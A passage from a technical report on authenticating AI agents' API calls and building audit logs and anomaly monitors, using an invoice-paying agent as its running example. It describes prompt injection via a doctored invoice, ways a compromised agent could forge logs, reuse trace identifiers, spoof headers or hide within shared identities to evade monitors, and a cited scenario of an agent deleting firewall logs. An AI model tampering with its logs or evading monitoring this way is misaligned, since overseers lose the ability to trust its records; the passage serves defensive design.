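In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider any such name inadequate. They argue that the receiver cannot learn from mutual TLS who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its deployment. SPIFFE, in their view, adds only a link between a key and a workload. They propose an Agent Identity Card that covers the developer, the code package, the operator and the context in which the agent runs, each with its own signature. An attacker who took over the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the developer's, because it would lack the developer's signature.

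InterSAGE is a position paper that leaves performance tests and detailed proofs for later work, so it argues that the card works but doesn't provide evidence. The argument is good when the agent and the API belong to different organisations. If the payments API and the invoice agent belong to the same company, the API's owners can look up who built the agent, but a bank that receives a call from somebody else's agent can't. The scheme also needs something to check the running program, because a signature on a code package shows that the developer approved the package, but not that this agent is running it.

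*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tries to close that gap. Its certificate is deliberately small, with an identifier, an organisation, a role, an issuer and dates. A separate signed token records the agent's approved model, its list of tools and a hash of its system prompt (the standing instructions its developers wrote). Each request is supposed to include a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment, which the receiving organisation compares with the token.

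ATI was tested in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five language models. With no defences, 43% of the attacks failed, mostly because the model happened to refuse. With every defence on, 84% failed. The checks added about 174 microseconds to each request. When an attacker secretly replaced the model, the new check raised the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100%. For an edited system prompt, the share rose from 27% to 100%.

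Those perfect scores are weak evidence of how the check would perform on a real network, because nobody could submit a false report in the simulation. The whole simulation ran in a single process, and the check compared the running model and prompt with the approved ones. On a real network, the caller's own machine produces the report, so an intruder who controls that machine could report the approved prompt while running another. Preventing this requires hardware that measures the software and signs the result, which the simulation lacked. Nguyen and Husain also leave aside instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, so the doctored invoice would get through the check.

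Another drawback of ATI for monitoring is that an agent's identifier changes whenever its key does. The identifier is a hash of the agent's public key, which prevents anyone from choosing a false one. Nguyen and Husain leave key replacement out of their design. If the invoice agent changed its key every half hour, as it does under SPIRE, it would have 48 identifiers a day, and a monitor would need some other way to link them.

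Supporters of workload identity can reasonably reply to both papers that AIMS already lets an issuer check the code before it signs, and that it allows, but doesn't require, extra attributes in credentials. A company can therefore refuse a certificate to a modified agent without listing the code's fingerprint in the certificate. Within one company this is probably enough. It doesn't help an outside organisation, which sees the name but not the checks behind it, unless the two sides agree on which attributes to include and what they mean.

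Other proposals focus on the agent's owner. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) suggests a credential that names both the agent and the person or organisation responsible for it. In its example, a company's network admits an agent working for Alice in research and development, and gives it her department's access rather than a guest's. The owner can sign the agent's request before it goes to the CA, act as a gateway that all requests pass through, or answer a question from the CA. However, a compromised agent could trick the owner into signing, and an attacker who took over a central gateway could approve any agent.

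It is most sensible to put a stable name in the certificate and record anything that changes often next to it. If the name included the model version, each upgrade would make the agent look like a new one with no history, and would require a change to the payments API's list of permitted callers. But the version should still be recorded. The invoice agent may start checking suppliers twice on the day the company upgrades its model, and a monitor with no record of the upgrade could flag the change as an attack.

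### What a shared identity costs a monitor

Companies often give many agents a single identity because it is convenient. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) describes another reason on platforms that host agents for other companies. Staff create agents for a particular chat channel or code repository, but they seldom have the authority to issue credentials for the outside services those agents will use. The agents therefore share one credential, and the outside service can't tell which agent did what. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes in this early, personal draft that the platform vouch for each agent with a signed token containing a meaningless, permanent identifier that it never reuses. The agent's readable name goes in a separate field, so renaming the agent doesn't disconnect it from its history.

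To calculate the loss for the invoice agent, suppose it has twenty copies, each making an average of 40 payments an hour, with invoices arriving at random and independently. The hourly count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The standard deviation is about 6.3 payments for one copy and about 28.3 for all twenty, which together average 800 an hour.

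If an attacker gets one copy to make 40 extra payments in an hour, the increase is 40 / 6.3, or about 6.3 standard deviations, compared with that copy's own history. That would almost never happen by chance. Compared with the total for all copies, the increase is 40 / 28.3, or about 1.4 standard deviations, and roughly 8% of normal hours are at least that busy. When *n* similar copies share an identity, the increase from an attack on one of them is √*n* times smaller, measured in standard deviations, than it would be if that copy were monitored separately.

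If the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations, an attacker could add about 18 payments in an average hour when each copy has its own identity, and about 84 when the copies share one. At £9,900 each, those payments come to roughly £178,000 and £832,000 an hour. Real invoices don't arrive independently, since every copy is busy at the end of the month, and this makes the total even more variable.

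The order of the calls gets lost as well. Suppose a doctored invoice has persuaded copy A to skip the supplier lookup while copy B works normally:

```
10:02:11  GET  /invoices/4711   copy A
10:02:12  GET  /invoices/4715   copy B
10:02:12  GET  /suppliers/208   copy B
10:02:13  POST /payments        copy A
10:02:14  POST /payments        copy B
```

The last column makes the missing lookup obvious. Without that column, the log would show two invoices, one lookup and two payments, which an honest agent might produce if both invoices came from the same supplier.

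Giving every copy a completely separate identity causes the opposite problem. A copy that runs for three minutes has no past behaviour to compare with, so the monitor has to use the baseline of the whole group of twenty. It therefore needs a group name to find that baseline and a name for each copy to separate their calls.

A company could put both in the SPIFFE ID, as in `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent/copy-7`, but then any server that keeps a list of exact names has to accept a separate name for each copy. The company could instead record each certificate's serial number, which is different for every certificate a CA issues. This only partly works with SPIRE, because the helper keeps one certificate for each registration entry, so two copies on the same machine that match the same entry receive the same certificate and key. The serial number also changes at each renewal. It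 can show which machine a call came from over the last half hour, but to tell copies on one machine apart, the agent's program has to attach its own identifier to each call.

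## What keeps the agent's identity attached to a call past the first connection?

The name in a certificate reaches only the server at the other end of the TLS connection. Often that server is a gateway, which sits between callers and APIs, applies rules to requests and forwards them. When the invoice agent sends `POST /payments`, the gateway checks the agent's certificate, decrypts the request and sends it on over a second connection:

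```
invoice agent --- connection 1 ---> gateway --- connection 2 ---> payments API

client certificate on connection 1:  spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent
client certificate on connection 2:  spiffe://example.com/platform/gateway
```

Engineers call this TLS termination. The second connection may also use mTLS, but it proves only that the gateway is calling, which is true of every request the payments API gets. Calls from the refund agent and the canteen agent both arrive under the gateway's name, possibly over the same connection, even though the company has given each agent its own identity.

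Kasselman and colleagues warn that load balancers and protocol translators often break the connection in the same way. A gateway can instead pass encrypted traffic through untouched, which preserves the agent's identity but prevents the gateway from reading the requests or applying rules to them.

### Forwarding the certificate

An HTTP request starts with header fields, which are lines of information about the request. The gateway can copy the agent's certificate into one of them. Companies have long done this with field names of their own choosing, and Campbell and Bishop (2023), in *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field*, set out a common format, also known as RFC 9440. The gateway encodes the certificate as text and puts it between two colons:

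```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Client-Cert: :MIIBqDCCAU6gAwIBAgIBBzAK...:
```

The payments API can now read the agent's SPIFFE ID, use it to decide whether to allow the payment, and record the ID in the log.

The header doesn't prove the agent's identity by itself, because the payments API never receives the signature the agent made in its handshake with the gateway. Certificates aren't secret either, so an intruder in the canteen agent could get a copy of the invoice agent's certificate and send it in his own `Client-Cert` header. The gateway must therefore delete or overwrite this header in every incoming request, including requests from clients that presented no certificate. The payments API must also refuse the header from anyone except the gateway, or an intruder who can reach the API directly can claim any identity.

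Campbell and Bishop point out that forgetting these steps does not "fail safe". Honest agents never send the header, so everything still works and ordinary tests pass. The company will find the mistake only if somebody sends a forged header and checks whether it gets through.

Session tickets cause a smaller problem because some TLS software doesn't keep the client's certificate when a connection resumes. The header could then be present on an agent's first calls but missing after the connection resumes. For gateways with this limitation, Campbell and Bishop advise turning off resumption for clients with certificates, or leaving the header out from the start if it might not be available later.

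Adoption of the standard header has been slow. Envoy, a popular open-source gateway, has its own header for passing on the client's certificate. In May 2026, almost three years after the standard came out, a user asked Envoy to support it (*Support RFC 9440 (Client-Cert / Client-Cert-Chain) HTTP header fields*, 2026). A company that uses products from several vendors may have to translate between formats.

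### Tying the access token to the certificate

A forwarded certificate identifies the caller but doesn't list its permissions. Many APIs rely on an access token for permissions, usually under the OAuth 2.0 standard. The agent authenticates to an authorization server, which decides what the agent may do and issues a signed token. The agent attaches the token to each call. Since the token is part of the request, a gateway can forward it unchanged, and the payments API can check the authorization server's signature itself.

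An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, fix this by tying the token to a certificate. The agent requests its token over an mTLS connection, and the authorization server puts a hash of the agent's certificate in the token. Decoded, the invoice agent's token might contain:

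```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "cnf": {
    "x5t#S256": "bwcK0esc3ACC3DB2Y5_lESsXE8o9ltc05O89jdN-dg2"
  }
}
```

The token lists its issuer, the agent, the API it is for, the permission it grants and its expiry time. The last field, `cnf` (short for "confirmation"), contains the SHA-256 hash of the certificate.

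When the agent calls the payments API, the API's server hashes the client certificate from that connection and compares the result with the value in `cnf`. If the two differ, the server must reject the call with the error `invalid_token`. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it with his own certificate, because the hashes won't match. He can't use a copy of the invoice agent's certificate either, unless he also has its private key.

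The binding protects an API only if the API enforces it, because a server that ignores `cnf` will accept the token from anyone. The standard also lets the authorization server issue an unbound token if an agent that normally uses bound tokens requests a token over a connection without mTLS. The payments API should therefore reject any token that has no `cnf` field.

Short-lived certificates make bound tokens awkward to use. A token stops matching when the agent switches to a new certificate, which happens about every half hour under SPIRE's default settings, so the agent has to replace an hour-long token before it expires. The old token still works on a connection the agent opened with the old certificate, but a new token won't, so the agent's program has to replace the connection and the token together. A program that doesn't do this will get occasional errors that are hard to explain.

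The gateway is a bigger problem, because the payments API can't compare hashes if the agent's certificate never reaches it. Campbell and colleagues don't specify how a gateway should pass the certificate on. It could use the `Client-Cert` header, which brings back the risk of forgery, or it could compare the hashes itself and forward only the token. The token would then effectively be a bearer token on the company's internal network, and anyone who stole it there could use it against an API that doesn't check the binding.

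### Signing each request

If the agent signs the request itself, the signature can pass through any number of gateways. The payments API verifies it with the agent's public key and doesn't have to rely on the gateway to identify the caller. Several standards do this, and they differ mainly in how much of the request the signature protects.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is an extension of OAuth. Practical DevSecOps' *What Are Sender-Constrained Tokens (DPoP) in MCP?* explains that the client signs every request with a private key to which its access token is bound. It does this by attaching a small signed proof that contains the request's method, address, the time and a unique identifier. The key doesn't have to be the one in the agent's certificate, so renewing the certificate need not invalidate the token. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the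 payment details, so it would still be valid if an intruder in the gateway changed £900 to £9,900.

The IETF's workload identity group has designed a similar mechanism, called a workload proof token. The agent first gets an identity token, in which the issuer has signed the agent's identifier and public key together, much as in a certificate. For each request, the agent signs a short-lived proof that names the recipient and includes an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. The proof can also include a hash of another token sent with the request, so that a thief can't use the proof with a different token. Kasselman and colleagues note that the format also suits message queues such as Kafka, where sender and receiver never share a connection. Their list of the proof's contents doesn't include a hash of the message body.

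HTTP Message Signatures can protect the body of a request. In the version for workloads, the agent must sign the method, the path, a digest of the body and its identity token. Any change to the amount or the account number changes the digest, so the payments API can reject the request. This makes them the best choice for payments. They also give the company a signed payment request that an outsider could check later, which an mTLS handshake can't provide.

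Kasselman and colleagues note that a signature over the `@request-target` field normally covers only the path and query, not the server's name. Suppose the company has a test copy of the payments API that accepts the same identities. A signed `POST /payments` sent to the test server would also be valid on the real one, unless the agent had signed the server's name too. Conversely, a genuine signature will fail if a gateway changes the path, for example from `/payments` to `/v2/payments`, before forwarding the request.

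Unlike mTLS, all these methods also allow replay. A signed request isn't tied to a connection, so someone who copies one from a gateway's debug log can send it again. If the payments API accepts the copy, the supplier gets paid twice, and both requests have a valid signature from the invoice agent.

The usual defence is to give each proof a short lifetime and have the API store the identifiers it has already accepted. If the twenty copies of the invoice agent make 800 payments an hour and each proof lasts a minute, the API has to store only about 13 identifiers at a time. But a busy API runs on several servers, which all need the same list. Otherwise an attacker can send the copied request to a server that hasn't received it before.

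### Acting for someone else

So far the invoice agent has acted on its own behalf. Now suppose Priya, who works in accounts, asks it to pay invoice 4711. She logs in to the authorization server in her browser, so the agent never handles her password. She then approves the agent's request for access, and the server sends the agent a one-time code through the browser. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, using its own credential to prove its identity.

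The token names Priya in its `sub` (subject) field and the agent in `client_id`. Kasselman and colleagues require the API to consider both, so the payments API can allow only what Priya and the agent are both permitted to do. Priya may edit a supplier's bank details but the agent may not, so the API would refuse if the agent tried to edit them on her behalf.

Copying the token from Priya's own session and giving it to the agent is quicker, but the token names Priya and the program she logged in with, so the agent gets all the access she has there, including the ability to edit bank details. The log also records the agent's payments as Priya's, even if there are forty in a minute while she is at lunch. A monitor has to compare the agent's calls with the habits of a human clerk, and after a few weeks her baseline is a mixture of the two. If the agent misbehaves, the company can't revoke its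 access without locking Priya out as well. Bound tokens make this shortcut harder because the agent would need a private key as well as the token.

Agents also pass work to one another. Suppose the invoice agent only reads invoices and hands each payment to a separate payment agent. The payment agent receives a token meant for calls to itself, and it shouldn't forward that token to the payments API. Under an OAuth standard called token exchange (RFC 8693), it can send the token to the authorization server and get a new one that records who has been involved:

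```
{
  "sub": "priya@example.com",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act`, short for actor, names the agent making the call, and the inner one names the agent before it. Under the standard, an API bases its decision only on the user and the current agent, and the earlier agents are listed only for information. The chain is therefore most useful in the log, where it shows that a strange payment began with the invoice agent. The authorization server writes the chain and neither agent signs it, so it is only as reliable as that server. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Priya and the chain is lost.

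If the payment goes through a bank with its own authorization server, the agent first exchanges its token at the company's server for a signed grant, then exchanges the grant at the bank's server for a token the bank accepts.

Even a correct access token usually permits more than the task requires. The invoice agent's token would work for any number of payments until it expired. The payments API may itself consist of several smaller services, such as one that checks for fraud and one that contacts the bank. If they pass the access token along, it can end up in a crash report, where an attacker could find it and use it for a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the first service exchange it for a transaction token, which is short-lived and contains the details of one transaction, such as this:

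```
user       priya@example.com
agent      spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent
action     pay supplier 208
amount     £900
id         txn-83f1
```

An attacker who stole this token couldn't use it to pay £9,900 or to start another payment. This protection works only if every service compares the token with the request it receives, and the company has to run another service to issue the tokens. A transaction token also doesn't help against a doctored invoice, because it records whatever payment is in the model's request.

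Priya may need to approve some payments when the agent requests them. Kasselman and colleagues insist that a click on "approve" in the agent's own window isn't enough. The authorization server should ask her directly, for example through an app on her phone, and issue a token for the payment once she agrees. This is sensible because the payments API would otherwise have to rely on the agent's claim that she agreed.

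### What MCP and A2A require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Its *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, makes authorization optional. If a server uses authorization over HTTP, the client must send a bearer token with every request, and the server must check that the token was meant for that server. Tools that run as local programs should get their credentials from their environment instead.

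MCP also forbids a server to pass its client's token on to another API, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for each one. If the invoice agent reached the payments API through an MCP server, the server would have to get its own token for payments. This rule prevents the worst kind of token reuse, but it doesn't require the new token to identify the original agent.

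The July revision doesn't require mTLS or DPoP. A company can add mTLS underneath, because a remote MCP server is now an ordinary web service, but it can't assume that every MCP client will support it. An optional extension covers agents that work without a user. Its recommended method is for the agent to sign a statement with its private key to get an access token. This strongly identifies the agent to the authorization server, but anyone who later steals the token can use it unless it is bound.

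Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and of the opening exchange between client and server. Each request is now self-contained, which makes servers easier to run, but a monitor can no longer use MCP's session identifier to group an agent's calls.

MCP's current design doesn't suit agents very well. Its maintainers write in their November roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026), that authorization assumes "a person with a browser" and that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. They plan to finish the DPoP specification and to work on agent identity and token exchange. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, although they describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a firm commitment. DPoP works only over HTTP, so *EPOP* (2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes a similar proof for other kinds of connection, including MCP's.

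The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is for calls between agents. Google started it, and the Linux Foundation now runs it. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, according to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a document that describes what the agent can do and how callers must authenticate. A2A Protocol's summary of the new version includes mTLS among the methods a card can list. A sample card in the documentation for Certified, a software package, requires mTLS to identify the caller and a token to establish what the caller may do.

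A2A doesn't require that combination. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same version, also includes plain API keys, so two agents can follow the protocol with neither mTLS nor an access token. A2A messages have no field for the caller's identity, as the gateway vendor API7 notes in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. The connection or the HTTP headers carry it instead, so a gateway can lose it, as with any other API. The new version lets an agent's operator sign its card, which protects the agent's description but not its calls.

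### Choosing a protection

The invoice agent's calls don't all need the same protection. If they go through a gateway, the company could use bound tokens for the two GET requests and have the gateway check the binding. The company could then add a signature to `POST /payments`, where a changed account number would cost it money.

| Situation | Suitable protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
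| The agent connects directly to the API, acts only for itself, and has fixed permissions | mTLS alone, with a list of permitted callers | A gateway added later will hide the agent's certificate |
| Permissions vary by user or task, and the server that ends the TLS connection can check the token | mTLS with a certificate-bound token | Behind a gateway, a stolen token may work for anyone |
| Calls pass through gateways that the API's owner doesn't fully trust, or a changed request would do serious harm | A signature on each request that covers the method, server name, path and body | An attacker can resend a copied request unless the API remembers its identifier |

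## What records of an agent's API activity can a monitor use?

A company can record the invoice agent's calls in four places: inside the agent's program, at a gateway, at the API, and on the network or operating system underneath.

| Where | What it can record | What TLS hides from it | Could a compromised agent omit or falsify the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | The model's input and output, and every tool call, including those that never leave the machine | Nothing, because it records calls before encryption | Yes, both |
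| Gateway or service mesh | Requests and replies that pass through it, the caller's certificate, and its own decision to allow or refuse | Nothing if it ends the TLS connection, otherwise the contents of every call | Only by going around it, or by putting false information in the request |
| API | The request and what the API did about it | Nothing | It can't hide a call, but can put false information in the request |
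| Network or operating system | Addresses, times, amounts of data and sometimes which program opened the connection | The method, path and contents of each call and, in TLS 1.3, the certificates | Not on the network, but an intruder who controls the machine can switch off a sensor there |

### Four views of one payment

Only the agent's program can record the text that the model read before it requested a payment. But the program logs its own activity, so an intruder who takes it over can falsify the log, for example by recording forty harmless lookups while the program makes forty payments.

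A doctored invoice gives an attacker less control than that. It changes what the model produces, but ordinary code still writes the log, so the log will correctly show a payment to the wrong account, provided the model has no tool that can alter the logs. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenario, the software-update agent had such a tool and cleaned up the firewall logs because someone asked it to.

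A gateway's log doesn't depend on the agent reporting its calls truthfully. A service mesh works similarly, but puts a small gateway (a proxy) beside every program to make mTLS connections for it. An intruder with enough control over the agent's container can sometimes bypass the agent's proxy, so it is better to record calls at the API's proxy.

The API's own log is the best evidence of what happened to the money, since a gateway may allow a payment that the API then rejects. For calls to AWS services, this log is CloudTrail, which AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends as a tamper-evident record. But each API records only the calls it receives, so the payments API's log doesn't show that the agent skipped the supplier lookup, which would have gone to a different API. If the API belongs to a bank, the company may never see the log.

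Encryption prevents a network sensor from seeing or logging what an agent sends. If the invoice agent keeps one connection open all morning, forty extra payments appear only as somewhat more data on that connection. The sensor is still good at detecting new destinations. Schiffer, a security architect at Akamai, which sells network-monitoring products, ran six agents on one small computer at home and found that they kept trying to query resources outside their assigned knowledge base. Network logs can be altered unless somebody protects them, so his claim that they provide an "unalterable forensic timeline" is too strong.

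A monitor learns more by comparing two of these logs than from either alone. If the agent's log contains 38 payments and the API's log contains 40, either the logging failed or something is hiding payments. (An honest agent can also cause a mismatch by resending a request after a timeout, so the comparison has to match individual payments as well as totals.)

### The minimum audit record

Kasselman and colleagues list seven items that an agent's audit log must record. They don't prescribe a format, so the field names here are invented:

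```
{
  "agent":       "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent",
  "user":        "priya@example.com",
  "resource":    "https://payments.example.com/payments",
  "action":      "create payment, £900, supplier 208",
  "decision":    "allowed",
  "time":        "2026-10-07T09:52:13Z",
  "trace_id":    "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c",
  "risk_state":  "attestation passed, no open alerts",
  "remediation": null
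}
```

The draft counts the action and the decision as one item, and the time and the correlation identifier (here `trace_id`) as another. The user field applies only when the agent acts for somebody. The risk state is whatever the company knew about the agent's condition that affected the decision. The last field would record, for example, that the company revoked the agent's access and why.

The log should also include refused requests. Ten failed attempts to edit a supplier's bank details do no damage, but a monitor should detect them.

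The list is a reasonable minimum for an investigator but slightly too short for a monitor. It doesn't require the result, and a payment recorded as "allowed" may not have gone through. It also doesn't require the model version or an identifier for each copy of the agent, both of which help explain a sudden change in behaviour.

The record should not contain the access token itself, because a thief could find it there. Kasselman and colleagues repeat the standard OAuth advice to log an identifier or a hash of the token instead. If the company logs hashes and later finds a stolen token, it can hash that token and search the record for every call made with it.

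Records also need fixed fields. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* advises against free-text logs because they are hard to query at scale. Free text is also easier to forge. If a supplier's name contains a line break followed by text that looks like a log entry, a program that logs the name without escaping it will write a false entry. A structured format such as JSON stores the line break as part of the name.

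### A verified name and a reported one

After the handshake, the server should store the SPIFFE ID from the agent's certificate with the connection and copy it into the record of every call. Behind a gateway, the server gets the agent's name from the forwarded certificate or the access token, and both have risks.

The agent can also report its own name in the request or in its logs, but this is much weaker evidence. The canteen agent can call itself "invoice-agent" by changing one setting, but it can't complete a handshake as the invoice agent without that agent's private key.

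The details an agent reports about itself are still useful, because the certificate doesn't identify the task, the model version or, usually, which copy of the agent is running. A monitor can accept these details as extra information about an agent whose identity the server has verified. It should keep the reported name and the name from the certificate in separate fields and raise an alarm if they don't match.

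### How single calls become a trace

The correlation identifier marks all the records that belong to one task. The usual format is a web standard called Trace Context, which puts it in a short string that travels with each request:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two digits are the format's version. The long number identifies the whole task, and the shorter one identifies the operation that made this call. The final `01` means the caller is recording the trace.

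A program that receives the string keeps the task's number, creates a new number for its own operation and records the caller's number as the parent. Each such record of one operation is a span. For invoice 4711, with shortened numbers, the monitor might collect these:

```
span   parent   recorded by     operation
a1     none     invoice agent   process invoice 4711
b2     a1       invoices API    GET /invoices/4711
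c3     a1       suppliers API   GET /suppliers/208
d4     a1       payments API    POST /payments
e5     d4       bank service    transfer £900
```

The monitor selects the records with the same task number, links each span to its parent and sorts the records by time. This makes a missing supplier lookup easy to see, even if twenty copies of the agent share a certificate and their calls overlap.

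In Model Context Protocol (MCP), the string goes in the request's `_meta` field. This became a convention in the MCP specification after several software libraries had adopted it. MCP no longer has sessions, so the string is a sensible way to group an agent's calls, but this works only if the client includes it.

The agent chooses the task number, so a compromised agent could, for example, label a bad payment with the number of an earlier task that did include a supplier lookup. mTLS doesn't prevent this, since the false number comes from the authenticated caller. A transaction token is safer because the company's server puts a unique identifier in the token and signs it.

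Companies that use traces for debugging often keep only a sample. A company that keeps a random 1% has a 99% chance of discarding the trace of any particular fraudulent payment. Sampling would also save little storage here. Twenty copies of the invoice agent that together process 800 invoices an hour, day and night, make 57,600 calls a day. At one kilobyte per record, the records take up about 58 megabytes a day, or 21 gigabytes a year.

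### Making tampering visible

Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that any later change can be detected. A common method is a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash of the previous one. If an intruder changes record 100, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in record 101.

He could fix this by recalculating record 101 and everything after it. To stop him, the company can sign each record with a key he doesn't have, or regularly copy the latest hash to a system he can't reach. Deleting the most recent records would leave a shorter but valid chain, and the company can use the copy to detect that too.

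A hash chain protects only the records in it. If the agent's program makes a payment without logging it, the next record links to the last one as usual, and the chain remains intact.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other measurements of running software. Its conventions for AI agents name the operations and fields to record. An `invoke_agent` span covers a run of the agent, and an `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool. The fields include the agent's name, version, model, conversation identifier and token counts.

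These conventions were designed for observing software rather than for proving who did what. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the agent's name is whatever the application provides. The only fields an agent span must always include are the type of operation and the model's provider, and the provider is the recording software's best guess. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that the coding agent Claude Code sets many of these fields itself. Honeycomb's customers can also rewrite fields on the way to the monitor, which helps them translate between formats but gives an intruder another place to alter the record.

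The conventions may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by 21 August. Older recording software should keep using its existing version of the conventions by default, so the records of two agents in one company may use different field names. A monitor that doesn't allow for this could mistake a software update for a change in an agent's behaviour.

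OpenTelemetry is still the sensible choice for collecting traces, because many products can read its format. The company should add the verified SPIFFE ID at the gateway or the API, where the agent can't change it.

### AEBA's signed events

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposes a format designed for security monitoring. Each event is a signed record of one action. An event for the invoice agent could look like this:

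```
{
  "aeba": "1.0",
  "id": "7c6e5b94-f8a1-4e9d-a3c2-b0d7f2e1c5a8",
  "agentId": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent",
  "hostRuntimeId": "host:finance-cluster-2",
  "ts": 1791366733,
  "seq": 14823,
  "prevHash": "3f4a8b2c...",
  "type": "tool.call",
  "category": "tool",
  "payload": {"toolName": "create_payment", "outcome": "allowed"}
}
```

`seq` is a number that increases with each of the agent's events, and `prevHash` links the event to the previous one. A separate wrapper contains the signature. The collector, which gathers events from many machines, must reject any event without a valid signature. The analysing software must reject events whose timestamps are off by more than a set limit (five minutes is recommended), unless the company follows a procedure for late delivery.

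Sharif expects gaps in the numbering to expose suppressed events, including those suppressed on the agent's own machine. Gaps do reveal events lost on the way to the collector, but an intruder who controls the program that assigns the numbers can leave out a payment and give its number to the next event, leaving no gap.

The signature has a similar limit when the agent signs its own reports. A valid signature shows which agent made a report, but a compromised agent can sign a false one. A blog post promoting the format, *AEBA*, describes this arrangement as "the agent process observing its own behaviour and signing the output". The software that runs the agent may sign instead. For agents that can't run AEBA's code, the post suggests a sensor on the same machine that reads network metadata and produces the same signed events. Such a sensor could report a connection to the payments API, but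 TLS would hide the amount and the account.

AEBA's required fields include neither the user nor a correlation identifier, so an event can follow AEBA's rules without meeting the minimum set by Kasselman and colleagues. If twenty copies of an agent shared one `agentId`, they would have to agree on the order of every event to maintain a single chain, so in practice each copy would need its own identifier.

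AEBA has a single author, Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI. The April version was due to expire on 17 October 2026, but he replaced it on 26 August with a version that runs until 27 February 2027. Anyone can renew a draft this way, and renewal doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it. His related draft, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), describes a general log format with the same kind of hash chain but makes signatures optional. AEBA has ideas worth borrowing, particularly its sequence numbers and signed notices of model changes, but it is too early to build a company's monitoring around the draft.

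### Calls that no log explains

A gateway can't record a call that goes around it. To prevent such calls, the company can block the agent's machine from connecting to anything except the gateway, and have the payments API refuse connections that don't come from the gateway. It can then use network logs to check that these blocks work.

Unregistered agents are harder to monitor. If Priya installs an agent on her laptop and lets it use her own login, the payments API logs its calls as hers. Network logs may show her laptop contacting a model provider, but plenty of ordinary software does that now.

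LoginRadius' *How to Build a Production-Ready Audit Trail for AI Agentic Systems* points out that logs also lose their forensic value when agents share credentials. Task numbers can separate one agent's calls from another's if both agents are honest, but an investigator may be trying to find out whether they are.

Logs can also fail to show who is responsible for an action when one agent passes work to another. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently recording who delegated the work or what the user wanted. They propose passing audit information along with the task, so that each system's records link the user's request to the permission given and the action taken. If the bank's log doesn't include the company's identifier, the company can't trace its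 request through the bank's records.

### What full logging costs in privacy

The most informative log would contain every request and reply in full, and everything the model read. For the invoice agent, such a log would put a second copy of the company's invoices, with names, addresses and bank details, in a system that engineers and security staff can search. OpenTelemetry therefore omits message contents unless the operator chooses to include them.

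AWS recommends masking personal data before it reaches the log. It suggests keeping operational logs for 7 days, records of model calls for 30 to 90 days, and audit records for as long as regulations require, often 7 years. A company that records payment calls only in its operational log would therefore delete the evidence after 7 days, although a supplier may take a month to complain about a missed payment.

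Masking can also hide the attack. If the log replaces every account number with asterisks, the monitor can't detect that a payment went to a new account. Sharif prefers hashes, which let a monitor recognise a repeated account without storing the number. An ordinary hash is poor protection, though, because UK account numbers have only eight digits. A laptop can hash all 100 million possible numbers for a bank branch within minutes and find the match. A keyed hash, which can't be computed without a secret key, prevents this as long as the people reading the log don't have the key.

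Deleting personal data conflicts with tamper-evidence, because removing a record breaks the chain. Sharif accepts that erasure may partly destroy the chain's integrity. A company can avoid most of the damage by encrypting each supplier's details under a separate key before it calculates the hashes. If a supplier has a legal right to erasure, the company destroys that supplier's key, which makes the details unreadable but leaves every hash matching.

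## How does a monitor decide that an agent's calls are abnormal?

The methods for comparing an agent's calls with its baseline differ mainly in what they measure, and one may easily detect an attack that another misses. Most of these methods are much older than AI agents.

### From people to programs

Dorothy Denning set out the general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* in 1987. She assumed that somebody breaking into a computer would behave differently from its normal users, for instance by repeatedly failing to log in or by running unfamiliar programs. Her system would keep a statistical profile of each user and flag activity that didn't fit, so it might detect an attack nobody had seen before. The alternative, misuse detection, searches for the patterns of past attacks, as antivirus software does.

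People are awkward to profile because they change jobs, work late and learn new software. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead. They recorded system calls, which are the requests a program makes to its operating system, such as opening or reading a file. For every call in a normal run, their method notes which calls come one, two and three places later. Their example has a normal run and a new run in which the fourth call has changed:

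```
normal   open  read  mmap  mmap  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
new      open  read  mmap  open  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
```

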